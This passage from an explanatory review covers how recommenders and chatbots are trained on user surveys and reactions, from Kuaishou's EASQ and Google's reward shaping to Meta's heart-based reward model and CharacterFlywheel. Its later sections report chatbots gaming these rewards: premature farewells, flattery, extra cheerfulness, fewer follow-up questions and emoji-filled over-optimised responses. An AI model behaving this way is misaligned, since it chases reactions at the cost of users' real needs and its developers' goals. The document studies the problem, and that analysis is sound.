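A positive $a$ means that the ranking network puts the two videos in the order the answers imply, and a positive $b$ means that the satisfaction network does. Training pushes $a$ upwards with a force of

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\partial a}=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(b-a)\big)$$

With a frozen reference, $b$ is fixed, so the push fades as the ranking network learns the pair and $a$ grows. In EASQ, the satisfaction network learns from the same answers, so $b$ tends to grow too and the push lasts longer. If an answer contradicts what the satisfaction network has learned from other answers, $b$ is negative and the push is weaker, which could in principle reduce the influence of careless answers.

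The effect is small when $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose the ranking network scores two videos equally and the satisfaction network gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The push is 0.0535 if the user preferred the first video and 0.0465, or 13% less, if the user preferred the second. With $\beta=1$, the pushes would be 0.8 and 0.2. A value of 0.1 makes more sense for chatbots, because the log-probability of a long response is a sum over many words and can easily change by ten or more during training. Gaps between two video scores are usually much smaller, so with $\beta=0.1$ the third loss pushes almost equally hard on every pair, whatever the satisfaction network predicts.

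A frozen reference also keeps a chatbot close to the model it started from. EASQ's reference changes with every batch of answers, so the loss on behaviour has to keep the ranker stable instead.

The formula also differs from DPO in using raw scores, $\hat y$ and $\hat s$, where DPO uses probabilities. The scores don't need to add up to one, because if both videos' scores were divided by the same total, the total would cancel out. But they must be positive to have logarithms, and the third loss depends on their ratio, while the other two depend on their difference. The loss on behaviour is the same for scores of 2 and 1 as for scores of 12 and 11. In the third loss, the log gap is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, and the push on the higher score is about six times weaker in the second pair. How much an answer counts can therefore depend on the general level of the scores, which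 doesn't affect the ranking. Replacing each score with its exponential would fix this, because the log of the ratio would then equal the difference.

The cancellation also requires the answers about both videos in a pair to come from the same user. Li and colleagues don't specify this, and few users answer often enough to supply many such pairs. If the answers come from different users, the difference may only reflect that one user is easier to please.

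In Kuaishou's offline tests, removing the third loss made rankings worse, as did replacing the groups of experts with single networks. Removing the side pathway hurt them most. The complete system ranked a video that the user had found satisfying first 47.7% of the time in one part of the platform and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best alternative. Kuaishou's team had rebuilt the alternatives on its own ranking framework, which makes the comparison more even but means that their original designers did not tune them.

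### Predicted answers as training data

The strongest alternative in that comparison was *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from Kuaishou and Renmin University that fills in missing survey answers before training the recommender. Its dataset had about 62,000 answers, 29% of them negative, from users with 6.5 million recorded interactions. *SAQRec* first trains a satisfaction model on the answers, with propensity weighting, and uses it to predict an answer for every interaction. The recommender then learns to predict both clicks and these imputed answers. It also uses the satisfaction model to sort each user's past clicks into nine groups, from most to least satisfying, so that it can treat a click on a disappointing video differently from a click on a good one.

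Removing the propensity weights lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking quality between 0 and 1, from 0.533 to 0.520. Removing the imputed answers as a training target lowered it to 0.525. The largest drop, to 0.514, came from removing the part that compares a user's past clicks with the videos that user had rated. Because the test measured how well each version predicted the user's next click, it shows that survey answers help predict clicks but not whether they lead to more satisfying recommendations.

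Imputed answers give the recommender millions of training examples, but all the information about satisfaction in them comes from the original 62,000 answers. If the satisfaction model wrongly predicts that people like a certain kind of video, the recommender learns the same error from thousands of examples. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues gradually mixed the recommender's own satisfaction predictions into the imputed answers. Starting in the third round of training worked best. When they started later, the recommender relied too heavily on the imputed answers and its rankings got worse.

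Google used predicted answers to change what a recommender gets rewarded for. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, worked on a system that retrieves candidates and learns by reinforcement learning, as chatbots do. It had received a reward based on engagement with each video it recommended. The researchers multiplied that reward by the predicted probability $\hat p$ that the user was satisfied, and cut it to zero if the probability was too low:

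$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{engagement}}\times\hat p & \text{if } \hat p>0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the engagement reward is the number of minutes watched. A user watches one video for ten minutes with a 60% chance of being satisfied, and another for six minutes with a 90% chance. Multiplying minutes by the chance of satisfaction gives rewards of 6 and 5.4, so the longer viewing still gets the higher reward. With the threshold, the rewards are 0 and 5.4. In live tests, both versions reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the version with the threshold significantly increased satisfying engagement.

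A threshold makes it important for predictions to be right on average. If they were all ten points too high, a threshold of 0.75 would admit videos with only a 65% chance of satisfying the user. This could easily happen because most survey answers were positive, so a model could learn to predict satisfaction for nearly every video. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore gave unsatisfied answers three to five times the weight during training, then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportions of satisfied and unsatisfied answers.

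Google's design also resembles EASQ. The satisfaction model shares the recommender's representations of users and videos, but a stopped gradient prevents the scarce survey answers from changing them. The recommender trains on engagement alone until the satisfaction model becomes useful.

### What a correlation of 0.2 allows

All of these designs rely on predictions that are often wrong. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models typically achieve a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, though some do better. At that correlation, the predictions explain only 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, the model would put two randomly chosen videos in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

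But a feed shows only the top of a long list, and small advantages add up there. Suppose a share $\mu$ of all candidate videos would satisfy the user, and the platform shows only the fraction $q$ with the highest predictions. If predictions follow a bell curve and the chance of satisfaction rises in a straight line with them, the share of satisfying videos among those shown is

$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

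where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ is the standard deviation of satisfaction, and $\varphi(z_q)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. For the top 1%, the last fraction is 2.67. With $\mu=0.6$ and $\rho=0.2$, the result is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.49 × 2.67, or 86%. The model is nearly useless for comparing two random videos, but it can still fill a feed with far more satisfying ones than chance would.

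That figure assumes that all of the variation in the predictions comes from differences between videos. A model can also score well by predicting which users are easy to please, which doesn't help to order anyone's feed. In Google's tests, a model given only the user's history and circumstances predicted answers about as well as one given only the video's identity, its creator and how long the user had watched. The table shows what happens if half of the variation comes from differences between users.

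| Videos shown | Predictions entirely about videos | Predictions half about users |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 60% | 60% |
| Top 10% | 77% | 72% |
| Top 1% | 86% | 78% |

A platform that publishes only an overall correlation or AUC doesn't show where in this range its model falls.

Real feeds would gain less than the table suggests because they also rank by engagement. If the ranker gave equal weight to predicted satisfaction and to an unrelated engagement score, the top 1% would again be about 78% satisfying, even with predictions entirely about videos. However, some of the error comes from people answering inconsistently, so the model may predict what they really think better than it predicts a single answer.

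Accuracy also varies by subject. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model worked better for some kinds of content (cats versus politics, for example) or some users than for others. Suppose the model can predict satisfaction with cat videos but scores political videos at random. The political videos at the top of the list would satisfy only 60% of users, yet rank alongside cat videos that satisfy 86%. An acceptable average correlation would hide the problem. Those platforms suggested collecting extra survey answers where the model does badly.

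The highest predictions are also the hardest to check, because platforms have survey answers only about videos that earlier versions of the ranker showed. When a new model gives its highest scores to videos that users have rarely seen, those predictions may be based on very few answers. This is another reason to give every video above the threshold the same boost, as Meta does, so that an extreme prediction doesn't raise a video more than a high one.

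### Results in live feeds

The only way to find out whether the predictions improve a feed is to try them on users. The table compares the live tests.

| System | Size or length of test | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's interest model | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Meta's return rule | 14 days | None reported | Sessions per user +0.03%, likes +0.17%, skips −0.19% |
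| EASQ | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | "Satisfied" +0.5 to 0.9%, "dissatisfied" −0.7 to −1.1% | Watch time +0.5 to 0.6%, forwards +2.1 to 2.2% |
| SAQRec | 7 days, 10% of traffic | None reported | Watch time per user +0.12%, ratio of positive to negative feedback +0.33% |
| Google's reward shaping | Over a month | Five stars +0.5%, one or two stars −1.9% | Likes +0.5%, dislikes −1.1%, dismissals −3.0% |

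Most of the changes are small, but Kuaishou considers even a 0.1% increase in watch time significant. The one large change came from Meta's interest model, which raised total engagement roughly ten times as much as EASQ raised watch time. Meta doesn't define total engagement or report the test's length or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

Meta published more detail about its return rule. The 95% interval for the change in sessions per user runs from 0.004% to 0.056%, so the rule probably brought people back more often, but the increase may be almost zero. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and negative feedback by 1.5%, both with margins of about 0.1. Bakhshi and colleagues label these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Percentage changes are more plausible, since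 sessions per user is not a percentage. They also report only statistically significant changes, so readers can't see which other measures stayed the same.

Survey answers improved in all three tests that reported them, but this is weak evidence because the systems had trained on those same questions.

Google's test deals with this problem best. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the satisfaction model had not used any of them as inputs or targets. The researchers measured satisfied engagement with a separate prediction model that had different inputs and a different structure, because a model tends to score its own recommendations highly. On this measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The work is older than its publication date, as the team presented *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* at a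 workshop in 2021.

No published test compares an add-on model with a ranker trained on answers in the same live feed. Kuaishou's watch time rose more with EASQ than with SAQRec, but the tests ran at different times and against different versions of the ranker. An add-on model also makes mistakes easier to undo. If the return question favoured the wrong videos, Meta could set the boost and demotion to zero and get its old ranking back immediately. In EASQ, the answers change the ranker's own weights, so Kuaishou would have to restore an older copy of the model or wait for new data to correct it.

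## Whether survey-corrected feeds leave users better off

In live tests of the survey-trained feeds from Meta and Kuaishou, users gave better survey answers, watched more or came back slightly more often. None of these results shows that users were better off. The survey results are also circular, because the feeds were trained on survey answers.

Suppose that a user's answer about a video, $a$, is the sum of the video's benefit to the user, $w$, and anything else that affects the answer, $b$. A cheerful ending, for example, might earn a video an extra star without making it more worthwhile. If the two parts vary independently and the model picks up both equally well, ranking by predicted answers raises the benefit by

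$$\Delta w=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}\,\Delta a$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If they are equal, only half of the improvement in answers is real. If cheerful endings are easier to predict than benefit, the real share is smaller still. A larger test would measure $\Delta a$ more precisely, but it couldn't separate the two parts.

Engagement and retention avoid the circularity, but they don't measure welfare either. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users come back as long as they get any net benefit. Even so, platforms normally use these measures. Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which a platform sets objectives: the weights in the value formula, launch tests of one or two weeks, comparisons over six to twelve months, and company-wide goals. The typical measures they list are clicks, views, daily users, revenue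 and quality scores. None is a survey, although some platforms do use surveys to judge launches.

### What Facebook's internal tests found

Between 2018 and 2022, Facebook ran several tests in which it evaluated a ranking on a measure other than its training target. The results became public through internal documents, which Cunningham and colleagues collected.

In a 2020 test, using "worth your time" predictions cut views of misinformation by 12%. The survey question doesn't mention accuracy, so the evaluation wasn't circular. But the result doesn't show how the change affected users.

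In 2022 Facebook tested a model that predicted which posts users would dislike, based partly on how often people clicked the small X in a post's corner. Ranking with this model raised "worth your time" survey answers by 3.3%. Answers that a post helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and answers that it led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Because the training signal was clicks on a button and the test measure was a survey, the improvement is more convincing than a rise in the answers a model was trained on, though it still concerns individual posts.

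The effects on broader survey questions were much smaller. In 2018 Facebook began ranking for what it called "meaningful social interactions". The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher than among users who kept the old ranking. Differences in whether users found the feed relevant, or said it showed people who mattered to them, were insignificant or barely significant even with large samples. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

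Instagram got a similar result when it hid like counts. Reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being didn't change. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works": platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but it is hard to make people happier in general.

### Why broad measures barely move

A ranking change affects only part of a feed, and the feed takes up only part of the day. Suppose people spend 5% of their waking hours on an app, and a better feed improves their mood by 0.2 standard deviations during that time. If the improvement ends when they close the app, their average mood over the day rises by only 0.01 on the same scale. This is hard to detect because sleep, work and health cause large differences in mood between people.

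According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An improvement of that size would take a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The number of answers needed in each of two equal groups to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

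The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For $d=0.05$, each group needs about 6,270 respondents. The table also shows how many people a platform would have to ask if 2% responded.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People asked per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 78,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 314,000 |
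| 0.02 | 39,200 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces these numbers. If their two answers correlate at 0.7, about half as many people are enough. But some real effects are smaller than any in the table. If 40% of Facebook's users had reported the highest satisfaction in 2018, a relative increase of 0.5% would bring the share to 40.2%. Detecting that reliably would take about 940,000 answers per group. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

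Many tests are also too short. Facebook once removed many quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. Even activity can take more than a month to show the effect of a worse feed, so a two-week launch test provides little evidence about well-being.

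Finally, an ordinary A/B test misses effects that reach users through other people. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If 1% of users get a new feed that rewards kinder posts, people have little reason to write differently. If 99% get it, people may well write kinder posts, but the remaining 1% will see those posts too. In both cases, comparing the two groups misses most of the feed's effect on what people write.

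### Experiments that re-ranked real feeds

Researchers outside the platforms can now run their own tests with a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends and rearranges them before the user sees them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election.

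Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that defied party stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets. Participants completed surveys when they joined, again just before the election, and again just before the inauguration in January 2025. The table compares the five rankings as a group with the platforms' own, using 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

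| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
| Experience of the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| General well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |

The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties but made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. Experience was measured by asking people whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline in experience came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, both of which brought in posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

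Well-being, measured by statements such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", hardly changed. With a standard error of 0.019, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053, so it was barely large enough to detect the kind of effect in the sample-size example. It also changed only a small part of people's lives, because participants spent about nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser and the extension couldn't alter what they saw on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the new rankings affected who dropped out.

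A shorter experiment shows how much the timing of a question matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) followed 1,256 people on X for ten days, leaving their feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added such posts to others'. They used short surveys inside the feed to ask people how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

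Moving hostile posts down reduced anger by 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, while adding them raised anger by 5 points and sadness by 4. But when participants reported after the experiment how they had felt while reading social media over the past week, neither group differed significantly from its control group. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. People may also have forgotten how they felt, and the later survey used a coarser five-point scale. With only the later survey, the researchers would have found no significant effect on emotions.

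Researchers can build their own rankings on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users around the same election. It compared a chronological feed, a feed ranked by engagement, and a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Nobody had trained the third feed to raise enjoyment, so this is a fairer test than most. But enjoying a platform isn't the same as general well-being, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts,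 so the loudest posts came from a small minority and appealed to a small minority.

### When removing bad posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt worse when they saw fewer unpleasant posts. For six weeks, the researchers' browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. The 664 participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before and after.

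Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people whose toxic posts were hidden. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so a shorter feed was not the cause. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding an angry post from a friend also hides what the friend is thinking about.

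The true effect may well be smaller. In an experiment of this size, an estimate has to be at least about 0.1 standard deviations to be significant, so significant estimates tend to be too large. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the ranking that demoted toxic posts changed well-being by only 0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.056. But that ranking moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and the questionnaire asked about good spirits instead of symptoms, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

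If the result holds up, a user might truthfully say that a friend's angry post was not worth their time and still be lonelier in a feed without any such posts. Item-level surveys can't detect this loss because they ask about one post at a time, and the loss comes from the whole feed. A platform would need a user-level survey to detect it.

### Does ranking matter little, or do the tests miss it?

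The lack of measurable effects on well-being has two possible explanations. One is that the order of posts matters little to well-being. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people supports this. It could reliably have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations if half of them had the old ranking, or 0.03 if only a tenth did, so lack of precision is a poor explanation for its null result.

Even leaving a platform improves users' emotional state only slightly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. A better ranking may therefore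 be unable to improve users' emotional state more than leaving does.

But people who leave lose the good posts along with the bad. Suppose that bad posts lower someone's well-being by 0.15 standard deviations and contact with friends raises it by 0.09. Leaving would improve well-being by 0.06, while a feed that removed only the bad posts would improve it by 0.15. Better ranking could therefore help users more than leaving does.

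The other explanation is that these experiments can't detect the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show one way this can happen in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the ranked feed on made people's opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts in the chronological feed. An experiment that only removed the ranking would have missed its effect on opinions.

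Neither switch significantly affected subjective well-being. But only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.05. The result is compatible with either no effect or a small one.

Averages can also hide effects on particular groups. An average improvement of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone benefits slightly, or that one person in fifty improves by one standard deviation and the rest don't change. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the effect of leaving Instagram from women under 25. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder.

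The first explanation is the better one for the direct effect of a ranking change on the average user's general well-being over a few months. That effect is probably below 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The evidence doesn't cover changes in what authors write, effects on vulnerable groups, or years of use. It is also of limited use for judging survey-corrected feeds, because none of these independent experiments ranked posts by predicted survey answers.

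### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare two feeds that differ only in whether the ranking uses predicted survey answers. Researchers would ask users whether single posts were worthwhile (using a question left out of training), how they feel while scrolling, what good and bad experiences they had in the past two weeks, and how their lives are going. The narrower measures, such as ratings of single posts, would show whether the new feed had changed anything, which makes a null result on the broader ones easier to interpret. The researchers should choose the measures and the groups of special interest in advance, and publish uncertainty intervals so that readers can tell an effect close to zero from an estimate too imprecise to be conclusive.

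Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take roughly three months to adjust to a ranking change, so the test should last well beyond that. Researchers should also contact people by email or phone to include those who have stopped using the app, who may have left because the feed made them miserable or because they found something better to do.

To include the effect on authors, a platform would have to give whole communities the same feed. This requires a larger sample because people in one community resemble each other. If 1,000 people answer in each city and 1% of the variation in well-being lies between cities, the sample must be $1+999\times0.01$, or about 11, times larger. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 69,000 answers from 69 cities in each group. A platform could also give the new feed to 10% of users in some cities and 90% in others. Comparing people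 who kept the old feed across the two sets of cities would show how much they benefit when more of their neighbours have the new one. Cities are an imperfect unit because many authors write for a national audience, but dividing users by country or language would leave far fewer groups to compare.

At the end, the platform could let everyone try both feeds for a few weeks and then choose one to keep. Unlike a survey answer, that choice has consequences for the user, and it is less impulsive than a click. The platform would have to require a choice and preselect neither feed, because a default can sway many people, as it did with hidden like counts.

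## Training chatbots on ratings and reactions from their users

Chatbot developers can choose which users to ask for feedback, as Facebook and Kuaishou do when they survey users about their feeds. For example, OpenAI decides when ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, and gets a pair of responses it can use to train a reward model. But most published work on chatbots uses feedback that users volunteer, such as a heart on a response or a complaint in the user's next message. This feedback concerns a single response, and most responses receive none.

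### A reward model built from hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on these hearts, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback.

They first checked which reactions predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. They controlled for the number of first-day requests, but this is still weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts, and people who take to the product quickly may both give more hearts and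 stay longer.

The training data consisted of one million examples from real conversations, which Meta says it analysed in de-identified form under its terms of service. Each example had up to ten turns of history, the latest request, the response, and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart or 0 if not. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers oversampled them to 100,000, or 10%. With $s$ for the label and $\hat p$ for the predicted chance of a heart, the reward model minimises

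$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[s\log\hat p+(1-s)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

Oversampling makes the predicted odds about 111 times too high, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This doesn't matter when the model is only used to rank responses, because correcting the odds would not change the ranking.

The loss doesn't need pairs, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss for annotators' comparisons. To measure how this affects accuracy, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it by whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single responses was 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Real hearts are harder to learn from. A 0 in the experiment meant that someone had rejected the response, but a user who leaves no heart may have disliked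 the response, or liked it and not thought to press anything.

The chance of a heart is therefore a product of two chances:

$$P(\text{heart}\mid x,y)=P(\text{pleased}\mid x,y)\times P(\text{reacts}\mid \text{pleased},x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the response. Surveys have a similar problem, but a platform can use what it knows about each user to estimate who tends to answer them. With hearts, the second factor also depends on the response itself, and training can change it.

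The reward model predicted hearts well, with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. The researchers also ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 requests and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in how often users gave it hearts in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is high enough to make the model a useful check before a release.

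However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. The result shows that the reward model can evaluate ordinary chatbots, but it is little evidence of how the model will evaluate a chatbot trained to score well on it. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

### Adding hearts to annotators' judgments

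To keep the chatbot helpful and safe, Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each model had its own set of requests. The chatbot wrote four responses to each request, that set's reward model selected the best, and training made that response more likely. A penalty limited how far the chatbot drifted from its starting point.

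The team trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with different weights on hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million requests.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
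| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reported helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% mean little, because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they mean that annotators would prefer the first version's response about 52% and 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but a reward model estimated it and no person compared the responses.

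The 9.7% rise may not be statistically significant. It means 1,097 hearts per million requests instead of 1,000, which gives a p-value of 0.034 if every request is an independent trial. But Meta randomised users, not requests, and one user may give many hearts. If each user made ten requests and the correlation between one user's reactions were only 0.02, the variance would be 18% higher and the rise would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% rise would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large.

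### What the extra hearts rewarded

Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too early. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one in the training data. After training, the chatbot responded to one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In another conversation, the version that gave hearts the most weight answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

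These farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share of responses from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% observed. The rest must have come from the warmer tone or other changes. It is hard to say how much better off users were. Suppose half of all responses had pleased users and 0.2% of pleased users had given a heart. A 28% rise could mean that 64% of responses now pleased users, or that half still did but 0.256% of pleased users gave a heart. A short survey of randomly chosen users in each group could distinguish the two, but Han and colleagues report only reactions.

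The way the researchers combined the reward models made the early farewells easier to learn. Only the heart model scored responses to the requests set aside for hearts, so nothing penalised an unhelpful goodbye. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for responses that already score highly on helpfulness, which would still allow a "bye" when the user is leaving.

### Meta's case against training directly on reactions

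Another team at Meta tried similar signals but decided against using them as direct training targets. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of how engaging responses were.

The team also trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Users volunteer the first four, while Meta can record the last, a measure of engagement, for every response.

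Predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. But the researchers found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit.

| Bias | What users do | What it teaches the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
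| Ending bias | Give a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good wishes | To prefer flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | Give very different mixes of positive and negative reactions in, say, romantic role-play and image requests | To score the type of conversation |
| Earlier context | Show their mood in earlier messages | To score how satisfied the user already was |

The last two biases matter less when comparing responses to the same request, because both responses share the same topic and history, and anything the reward model adds for those cancels out. But a model that mostly predicts reactions from the topic has learned little about which response is better. The first two biases don't cancel, since one response may ask a question while the other gives an answer, or one may end plainly while the other ends with flattery.

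Meta therefore uses the signals only to help rank candidate responses. For each request from recent conversations, a model writes several responses and a reward model scores them. If the best response scores high enough, the chatbot is trained to imitate it. The ranking partly depends on predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. This is safer than reinforcement learning, which can push the model step by step towards ever stranger responses, because the signals only affect which of the already written responses is chosen. A bias could still build up over many rounds of imitation.

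Chatbots can also be over-optimised for annotator-based rewards. According to the reward model, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor on users' requests, far higher than usual, but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. When Meta released it to some users, average use per active user fell by 2.9%. Its responses were also full of emojis. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

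Removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough to remove it from the chatbot. The team once hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team now also cleans up the conversations used for training.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with use among active users rising by up to 19.4%. Each version included many other changes, so these results don't show whether reactions helped. They also don't show whether users benefited, because annotators, reward models and A/B tests all measured how engaging the characters were.

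The paper appeared eight months after the one on hearts, but it covers models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025. It is therefore not evidence that Meta tried training directly on hearts and later gave it up.

### Learning from a thumbs-up without a pair

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings of individual responses without first building a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to responses that someone has labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

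As in DPO, the method measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, $r=\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. DPO compares this with the same quantity for a rejected response. KTO compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the average of $r$ over the chatbot's own responses:

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

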